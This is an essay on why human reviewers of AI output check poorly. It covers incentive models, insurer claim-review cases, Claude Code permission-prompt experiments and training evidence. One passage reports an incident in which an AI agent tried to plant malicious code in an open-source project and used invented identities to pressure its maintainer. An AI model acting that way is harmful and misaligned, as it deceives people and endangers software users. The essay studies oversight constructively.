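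In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job, and their result is less encouraging for bonuses. People recruited online fact-checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models, in some conditions with help from an AI assistant. An accuracy bonus didn't significantly improve accuracy or stop people from relying on the assistant too much. Raters who could earn the bonus were right 67.3 per cent of the time, against 68.9 per cent for raters working unassisted. Changing what the assistant displayed did more to reduce over-reliance. Raters over-relied on it when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found.

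Under the effort model, a bonus can fail when a rater can't tell a true sentence from a false one however long they look, because extra effort then catches almost no errors. Where effort does help, small bonuses seem to have small effects. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies of people answering mathematics questions alone and with a chatbot. In 19 of 27 comparisons, average accuracy was higher in the pilot that paid a small bonus for correct answers.

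*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of research on how people make decisions with AI, found that 41 of 88 papers mention a base payment but no bonus. Participants in those studies may have earned the same whether or not they checked the AI, so the results are a poor guide to the behaviour of staff who answer for their decisions. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that having a stake in the task matters. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, and five of those nine gave online workers a task in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no such bias gave experts a task from their own field. Experts know more as well as care more, so the difference can't be attributed to motivation alone.

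### One dangerous command

Missing an error cost the participants in these experiments a few pence or dollars. Anthropic has data from a setting closer to daily work. Claude Code, its AI programming agent, traditionally asks the user's permission before running a command. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check, auto mode, would take over most of these decisions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the change.

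A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran, even when a tester approved them. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

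The testers would have added very little as a second check, because they blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the automated check. If each tester had reviewed whatever the automated check let through, and behaved the same way, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6 per cent.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could sensible learning, because someone who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another. Part of the decline may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people, and those who click fastest get through the most prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company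 chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

The low catch rate is about what the effort model predicts for the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic mentions no reward for catching anything. A developer whose own files were in danger might catch more. Anthropic's account of the experiment also omits how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked to reach 89 per cent.

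Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify letting it work for longer without interruption, which is a good reason for an outside team to repeat the experiment. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too wide for a modest bias to explain. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval wear people down, but points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads.

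Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, but they weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Flagged sessions are also an unusual sample.

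### Why users reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that rate alone is almost no evidence of how well they check. If 10 of every 1,000 commands are harmful, a careful user who stops all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, approves 97 per cent, but so does a user who stops 30 at random and, on average, catches fewer than one of the harmful ones. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and many users have changed their settings so that some commands no longer produce a prompt.

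The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Incentives would explain the difference well. A user who accepts a bad plan soon has to spend hours fixing code they didn't want. A dangerous command may do no harm, and when it does, the loss can fall on an employer or a customer weeks later. In the terms of the model, a plan is more likely to be wrong, and a mistake in it harms the user more.

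Other explanations fit just as well. A user may reject a plan to ask for changes, without having found an error. Plans are also easier to understand than permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. More effort won't help a user who can't tell what a command does, so this is partly a failure of ability.

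The number of requests also matters, because a plan comes up only occasionally, while a single session can bring hundreds of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or "a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust. The need to keep moving is an incentive to approve, since each refusal delays the user's own work.

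For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they reviewed the code that AI agents wrote and how they handled agents' requests to act. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They can't all be careless in general, since they reviewed the code carefully. The difference fits an explanation based on incentives, because code stays in the project under the developer's name, while an action such as reading a secret file may leave no trace in the project.

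Developers don't seem to skip close review because they are unaware of the danger, either. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. They may have used agents more and heard about more problems. The survey relies on self-reports, and Wu and colleagues didn't try to recruit a representative sample.

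### Reviews at a company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief wanted AI to double their output. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests (proposed code changes) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month for each active developer. If reviewers had been missing many more errors, some should have surfaced later, but the available measures showed no sign of this. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones did not rise.

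The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful review to give, which they spread over twice the workload. A lack of time could explain this pattern as easily as a lack of reward.

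Perhaps the reviews that no longer happen used to catch few faults, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. Some faults may also have gone unnoticed so far, and developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that counting reverts and quick fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

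The company's reviewers didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. After allowing for author, month and size, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes and were no less likely to get a human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

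Those figures cover only code that somebody reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the public code-hosting site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) helps to explain the mixed picture. In its data, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very prolific contributors could account for it. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 per cent of their starting level where the author had used AI and 46 per cent where there was no sign of it. Since comments fell steeply for both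 kinds of change, willingness to trust the AI's work can't be the only cause.

Some people check carefully without being paid to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents with internet access could carry out cyberattacks. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* records that the maintainer refused.

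The maintainer had help from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had spotted the malicious code and posted a warning, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters reporting. Two accounts controlled by the agent disputed the warning, and the student began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious.

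A maintainer has far more at stake in a project than a paid tester has in a practice exercise, and the student put effort into code that nobody had assigned him to check. One refusal isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, though, and this one followed a stranger's public warning. AISI described the margin between failure and success in several of the agents' attempts as narrow, because it depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier.

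## Output targets and uneven blame

The payments clerk's manager appraises her on proposals cleared and supplier queries answered. Every minute she spends reading a delivery note lowers one of those figures, and he tracks nothing that her reading would raise. This gives her a reason to check less carefully, though nobody has told her to and her manager would be alarmed to learn that she did.

### When output and checking compete

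Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. They illustrated the problem with a dispute over paying American teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected the extra effort to go into whatever the tests covered, at the expense of things like curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina even gave her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

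A simple version of their model fits the clerk. Let *x* be her output and *y* the checking she does. Her payoff is

*wx + vy − (x² + y² + 2gxy)/2*,

where *w* is the reward for output and *v* is her own reward for checking, such as pride in doing it properly. The last part is the burden of the work. The number *g* measures how much the two activities compete. If it is zero, doing more of one makes the other no harder. If it is positive, each extra payment cleared makes careful checking more of a strain. She adds to each activity until the last bit brings in what it costs her, which gives *w = x + gy* and *v = y + gx*. Solving for checking gives

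*y = (v − gw) / (1 − g²)*.

The reward for output appears with a minus sign, so raising it lowers checking whenever output and checking compete. In the table, *g* is 0.5 and *v* stays at 0.6.

| Reward for output (*w*) | Output (*x*) | Checking (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

The clerk in the bottom row cares about checking just as much as the clerk in the top row. Her manager sees output rise ninefold but has no figure for the checking that disappeared. He can raise *w* without offering her money, through an appraisal, a league table on the office wall or a sharp question about the backlog.

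Whether the manager has made a mistake depends on what checking is worth. Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 to the company and a unit of checking is worth 1.2. The best reward for output is then the value of output minus *g* times the value of checking, or 0.4. A reward of 1.0 would be right only if checking were worth nothing. With checking worth 1.2, the combined gain to the company and the clerk, net of her effort, is about a quarter lower at a reward of 1.0 than at 0.4. Paying her for accuracy as well would raise *v*, but that gets very expensive as the AI's errors become rare.

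For their starkest result, Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker can move her attention freely between tasks and will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. On a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she divides it as her employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task draws all her attention to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the other task well. This could explain why home-improvement contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays infuriate homeowners. A builder chasing the bonus would skimp on the details that nobody can write into a contract.

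All of this assumes that *g* is positive, which isn't guaranteed. If reading a supplier's file to check a payment also helps the clerk answer that supplier's query, the two activities support each other, and a stronger reward for answering queries would lead to more checking. Usually, though, they compete for the same hours, and probably for the same mental energy. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* discusses a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12 per cent more mental fatigue, though a survey can't establish that the oversight caused the fatigue. The software company that set out to double its output also fits the model, since the share of changes with a human review fell as output rose. However, there was no similar company without the target for comparison.

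An employer can also encourage checking by removing other work that competes for the checker's time. Holmström and Milgrom show that restricting other activities can substitute for a reward, and that it often makes sense to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The company could hand the suppliers' queries to a colleague. That would free some of the clerk's time, but it wouldn't deal with the target for proposals cleared, because the number of checks and the care taken over each one are part of the same task and can't be assigned to different people. Manufacturers that pay by the piece often inspect quality closely for this reason.

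### When to stop a payment

A clerk who has read every page of a file still has to decide whether to hold the payment, and she may let it go even if she has doubts. Let *F* be the cost of a false stop and *M* the cost of a miss. If a payment has a chance *p* of being harmful, holding it costs *(1 − p)F* on average and approving it costs *pM*. Holding it is the cheaper choice when

*p > F / (F + M)*.

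Suppose holding a harmless payment costs the company 200 dollars in staff time and supplier goodwill, while releasing a harmful one costs it 100,000 dollars. The company should then hold any payment with more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful. For the clerk, holding a harmless payment brings a complaint, which counts as 1 unit of trouble. Releasing a harmful one brings her 20 units if someone traces it to her, but that happens only one time in ten, so the average is 2 units. She will therefore hold a payment only if the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + 2), or about 33 per cent.

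Approving a payment with a 5 per cent chance of being fraudulent costs the company 5,000 dollars on average, while holding it costs 190. The clerk loses an average of 0.1 units by approving it and 0.95 by holding it, so she approves it despite having checked it carefully.

The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is hard to close. Even if the company traced every miss to her, she would hold only payments with more than about a 5 per cent chance of harm. To bring her threshold down to its own through blame alone, without tracing a larger share of misses, the company would have to raise her penalty for a traced miss from 20 units to 5,000. Alternatively, it could reduce the trouble that a false stop causes her from 1 unit to 0.004. A manager who never complains about a held payment would come close to that, and this would be far easier to arrange than a 5,000-unit penalty.

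False stops bring the clerk much more trouble than missed frauds because everyone can see them. The supplier calls, the colleague who wanted the payment sent that day asks who is holding it, and the system shows the clerk's name and the time. Within a day or two, someone establishes that the payment was legitimate. A missed fraud comes to light weeks later, when the company can blame the AI vendor, the person who changed the bank details or the manager who set the quota. When the clerk stops a real fraud, no money is lost, so the stopped payment looks like another delay unless somebody investigates.

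Using the right threshold would also make her look incompetent. Of the payments with a 5 per cent chance of harm, 19 out of 20 are fine. At the company's own threshold of 0.2 per cent, holding 500 payments would stop one harmful payment and delay 499 good ones. A manager who judged her by how often she was right to hold a payment would tell her to hold fewer.

The threshold affects her effort too, because a check is useful to her only if it could change her decision. Suppose she could look up whether a supplier changed its bank details last week, and that a recent change raises the chance of fraud from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The company would want her to look, since it would hold the payment if she found a change. But she would approve it either way, so for her the search is a waste of time.

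### Insurance doctors at Cigna

Reviewers at health insurers in the United States have worked under this kind of pressure, and the public record of it is detailed. The software causes harm here when it wrongly rejects a claim for care, and the reviewer corrects the error by approving the claim. The patient bears most of the harm and, like the supplier whose money went to a fraudster, is outside the chain.

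Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PXDX, which is much simpler than modern AI, compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it, and flags any mismatch. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

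Every month, Cigna gave its doctors a scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that takes about 40 hours. At two minutes each, the time the payments clerk needs for a proper check, it would take more than 4,000 hours, or two months' work for about twelve people.

One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor. Cigna refused to pay 350 dollars for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test. One Cigna document estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PXDX refusal.

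Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It added that these reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

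The scorecards fit the multitask model because they measured how many cases doctors handled, not how carefully they reviewed them. But the scorecards can't be the whole explanation. If former employees are right that the doctors didn't see patient records, even a doctor who wanted to check carefully lacked the information to do it. Muney told the reporters that an ordinary review could cost more than paying the claim. On this account, Cigna's managers chose to do without individual reviews, whereas the clerk's manager weakens review by accident.

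### Staying close to the prediction at naviHealth

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's customers are Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing home. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), reporters at the health news site STAT found that naviHealth told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted, and later narrowed the margin to 1 per cent. They also found that when staff argued that a patient needed longer, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. STAT's own summary, in the Online Journalism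 Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that employees who didn't keep to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

A one per cent margin leaves very little room for judgement. If a case manager has 20 patients with a predicted stay of 16.6 days each, the predictions add up to 332 days and the margin is just over three days. One patient who needs five more days exceeds the margin for all 20, unless others go home early. An output target discourages disagreement indirectly, because disagreeing takes time, whereas a target like naviHealth's counts the disagreement itself against the person who disagrees. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers have to defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation.

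UnitedHealth disputes this account. When patients' families sued in November 2023, it told Healthcare Dive that the case had no merit and that coverage decisions followed the government's criteria and the terms of each plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only doctors can refuse it. The company says doctors decide case by case without relying on the algorithm.

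The two accounts are partly compatible. UnitedHealth accepts that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, so a prediction can influence when ending coverage is considered, even if a doctor makes the decision independently. The company's account is harder to reconcile with records obtained by the STAT reporters Ross and Herman. These show that a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The patient's insurer refused payment two days later. That insurer was another naviHealth customer, not UnitedHealth, and one case can't establish how often this happened.

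### The lawsuits

The case against UnitedHealth is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived are contract claims about UnitedHealth's written statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members paid premiums for a review they didn't get.

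The most useful evidence about incentives may still be to come. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records since November 2017 of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict. The court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the algorithm in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at once, the increase doesn't show the algorithm's separate effect.

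By September 2026 no court had decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may change, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts shouldn't second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, wrote in late September that Cigna was still fighting a separate suit over PXDX, and that Humana, another naviHealth customer, faced a suit much like the one against UnitedHealth.

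The Lokken complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. As Potter explains, the 90 per cent figure covers only the refusals that somebody challenged, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It is therefore not the algorithm's error rate, although people often quote it as one. Across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed against about 12 per cent of refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

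The appeal rate affects a reviewer's incentives more than the success rate of appeals does, because wrong refusals come to light mainly through appeals. Suppose an insurance doctor, like the payments clerk, receives 1 unit of blame for wrongly overruling the software and 20 for a wrong refusal that someone traces back. If patients appeal 5 per cent of the time, as Cigna expected, the doctor minimises expected blame by overruling the software only when a refusal is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. At an appeal rate of 0.2 per cent, the threshold is 96 per cent. It would be lower if wrongly refused patients appealed more often than others, and higher if nobody told the doctor about successful appeals.

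### Too much blame for misses

Punishing misses severely can make reviewers stop too much. After a fraud reaches the newspapers, the directors of the clerk's company might announce that they will dismiss anyone who approves a fraudulent payment. If dismissal is as bad for her as 20,000 false stops, and the company now traces every miss, she will hold any payment with more than a 0.005 per cent chance of being harmful. With the better AI, an ordinary payment has a 0.1 per cent chance, so she holds every payment she hasn't had time to check. Holding all 200 payments takes no more attention than approving them all, but it costs the company almost 40,000 dollars a day and prevents losses that average 20,000.

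Blame gives the reviewer a stronger reason to open the files, which raises *v* in the multitask formula. When the reward for output is 1.0, raising *v* from 0.6 to 2 increases checking from 0.13 to 2 but reduces output from 0.93 to zero. Holmström and Milgrom describe a similar problem with contractors who own their equipment. Because they bear any loss in its value, they may use it too cautiously or spend too much time looking after it, so the customer has to offer a stronger reward for output. An organisation that increases the blame for misses likewise has to give reviewers more reason to let good actions through. Reviewers have to respond to this blame even though some of it may serve mainly to protect the organisation.

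Uneven blame can also encourage defensive overrides. If a doctor expects harsher criticism for following a wrong recommendation than for ignoring a right one, rejecting the AI's advice is safer for the doctor even when the advice is probably good. STAT reported the reverse pressure at naviHealth, where disagreeing with the software was the riskier choice. Even without a threat of blame, Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode the better AI so often that they were less accurate than the AI alone. Hallsworth suggests another motive: professionals who resent an AI for taking over the interesting part of their work may start rejecting its output out of boredom, mischief or ill will. A high rejection rate is therefore no better evidence of careful checking than a high approval rate.

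When both kinds of mistake bring blame, the safest choice is often to pass the case to someone else. At naviHealth, coordinators can do this by referring a case to a medical director. UnitedHealth told the court that about 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays and that naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. If each coordinator referred one more doubtful case a day, each director would have about twelve more sets of patient records to read every day.

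## Why training, written policy and activity monitoring can leave the problem in place

If the payments company discovers that its clerks approve most proposals unread, it could send them on a fraud course, write a stricter procedure or record what they do on screen. These measures are easier to arrange than new targets or new pay, and each can help. But a course doesn't change what a clerk gains by finding an error, and a procedure or recording changes her incentives only if somebody acts when she doesn't check.

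### What a fraud course changes

In the model of a reviewer's effort, training raises the chance that a given amount of effort will catch an error. Suppose a clerk who checks every file fully finds half the errors before the course and 80 per cent after it. Call this share *k*, so that her catch rate at effort *e* is *ke*. With *R* as her reward, *p* as the error rate and the same cost of effort as in the earlier dollar example, she chooses

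*e = pRk*,

up to the maximum of 1, and her catch rate is *k²pR*.

With *R* at 5 dollars and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the course raises the share of errors she catches at work from about one in 800 to one in 310. In the end-of-course test, she checks everything because she wants to pass, and the course raises her score from 50 to 80 per cent. The company would have good evidence that its training worked, although nearly every wrong payment would still get through.

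The same course is much more effective for someone who already has a reason to check. If the clerk gained 1,000 dollars from each correct output, the course would raise her catch rate at work from 25 to 64 per cent. Training also helps when it makes the check easier, for instance by teaching her that a glance at the date of the last change to a supplier's bank details exposes most frauds.

### Doctors who know more than they do

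Medicine has the clearest measurements of the gap between knowledge and practice, because researchers have tested the same people on both. In *Strained Mercy*, Das and Hammer (2004) studied more than 200 medical providers in seven neighbourhoods of Delhi. They first gave each provider five hypothetical patients, known as vignettes, and noted the provider's questions, examinations and treatments. Interviewers then sat in each provider's clinic for a day and recorded what the provider did with real patients.

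Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, used a stricter test of practice on 340 practitioners in rural Bihar. Instead of an observer, they sent an actor posing as the father of a sick two-year-old, so the practitioners didn't know which visit was the test. The "know-do gap" is the difference between what people know and what they do at work.

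| Study | What the provider did | In vignettes | With real or test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Hammer | Asked about fever in a case of diarrhoea | 50% | 28% |
| Das and Hammer | Asked about fever in a viral throat infection | 58% | 16% |
| Mohanan and colleagues | Gave potentially harmful treatment for diarrhoea | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Mohanan and colleagues | Gave the correct treatment for pneumonia | 8.8% | 13.0% |

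In Delhi, the gap between what providers did in the vignette and with patients was widest among those who knew most. For the throat infection, providers who were one standard deviation more competent were 26 per cent more likely to ask about fever in the vignette but only 4 per cent more likely with a patient. Similarly, the trained clerk shows most of what she learned only in the test.

Some of the gap in Delhi came from a shortage of time. Salaried doctors in public clinics spent about three minutes less with each patient than private providers. Adjusting for the number of patients they saw per hour reduces the difference to 1.6 minutes, which is still large when the average consultation lasted less than four. Private providers, who depend on patients coming back, asked more questions and carried out more examinations, but they also gave out more unnecessary medicine. One of them told Das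 that he knew the World Health Organization recommended only rehydration salts for diarrhoea, but that a mother sent home with nothing else would take her child to another doctor.

Vignettes have a weakness, because describing an examination is easier than doing one. Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, avoided this by comparing doctors with themselves. A doctor from their team sat in on consultations in the Arusha region of Tanzania and ticked off the steps that the national protocol required. All the doctors had learned the protocol and had the equipment to follow it. On average they carried out about half the steps, and about ten percentage points more when the observer first arrived. They then fell back towards their usual level while the observer was still in the room. At the clinics where the team also interviewed patients, doctors whom nobody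 observed didn't change.

Nobody taught these doctors anything between patients, so the extra ten points can't have come from new knowledge. Nearly all the improvement was among doctors in government clinics. Elsewhere, where local managers usually had more say over hiring and pay, doctors changed little when the visitor came. Leonard and Masatu infer that these doctors were already working close to their best. However, the comparison with unobserved colleagues rests on only nine observed doctors, and some organisations had too few patients to judge.

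The Bihar results show that incentives don't explain every failure. Four-fifths of the practitioners there had no formal medical degree, and only 3.5 per cent chose the correct treatment for diarrhoea even in the vignette. For pneumonia, they did slightly better with the actor than in the vignette. Such practitioners have a great deal to learn, and Mohanan and colleagues recommend monitoring and incentives in addition to training.

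The gap between what people know and what they do differs from one task to another. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (2025) covers Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, where more than 75 per cent of healthcare providers were familiar with the essential guidelines. If they had all applied what they knew, adherence would have risen by 38 to 47 percentage points for dehydration but only 5 to 12 points for pneumonia and other severe respiratory infections. An organisation could use the same comparison to judge whether its reviewers need a course, by testing them on known errors and then measuring how many similar errors they catch at work.

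A know-do gap can arise without a financial motive. In *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2025) sent actors on more than 2,000 visits to providers in India to describe a child with diarrhoea. Of the providers who knew that antibiotics were inappropriate, 62 per cent prescribed them anyway. The researchers estimate that perfect knowledge would cut prescribing by 6 percentage points, whereas getting providers to act on what they knew would cut it by 30 points. Using randomised experiments, they traced the gap to providers' belief that patients want antibiotics and found no role for profit. In a separate experiment, patients showed no preference for providers who gave antibiotics.

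*What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea* (Wagner, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on rehydration salts that supports the same conclusion. Providers' belief that patients don't want the salts, whether correct or not, explained 42 per cent of the failures to prescribe them, while financial incentives explained 5 per cent. The clerk, too, acts on what she thinks other people want. If she wrongly believes that her manager prefers speed to care, he can easily correct her. But if she believes it because he complains about every held payment, she is right, and he would have to change what he does.

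### Phishing drills

Office security training is closer to the clerk's job, because employees have to spot a rare harmful message among many harmless ones. Phishing emails trick people into opening a dangerous link or giving away a password. Many employers send harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The hospital group sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. The others who clicked saw training that was either general or tailored to the email, presented as a plain page or an interactive exercise. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. How recently someone had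 completed the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

More than half of the training sessions for people who clicked on a phishing email ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24 per cent of users formally completed the material. Training takes effort, and an employee who gains nothing by avoiding phishing emails has little reason to study how to avoid them. Users who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later phishing email, perhaps because the exercise worked or because conscientious people are more likely to finish exercises.

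Ho and colleagues also report two earlier experiments by Lain and colleagues. The first followed 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found no benefit from the training page and some evidence of harm. In the second, smaller experiment, training helped a little, but no more than an email that only warned of consequences for failing again. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit mainly from being reminded of the phishing threat. But the warning also gave employees a reason to be careful, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the reminder.

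Drills without consequences may even make people bolder. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 test emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of that difference exists because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger among employees who engaged with the page than among those who dismissed it. One possible reason is that those who engaged had learned that a click leads to nothing worse than a web page.

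However, pages that appealed to emotion or to mental shortcuts, or that explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the repeat clicking. The training at this university was not randomly assigned, so these estimates depend on how well the statistical adjustments worked.

Training seems to have done better at the organisation in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which combined regular test emails with immediate feedback for a year. The share of successful attacks fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. New recruits made up less than a tenth of the workforce but about a quarter of those caught, as one would expect if they hadn't yet learned what to look for. The falling rate on its own is weak evidence of learning, because easier emails later in the year could also have produced it. In the San Diego trial, some emails fooled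 1 or 2 per cent of people and others fooled more than 30 per cent.

### Teaching people to doubt the AI

Courses on the use of AI often warn people not to rely on it too much, but there is less evidence on these courses than on phishing drills. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half saw sound AI recommendations for six cases, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The training didn't protect the doctors from bad advice, though the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course.

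In a laboratory study for *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated technical plant with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training looked up more information before accepting its later diagnoses, but this didn't reliably stop them from following a false one.

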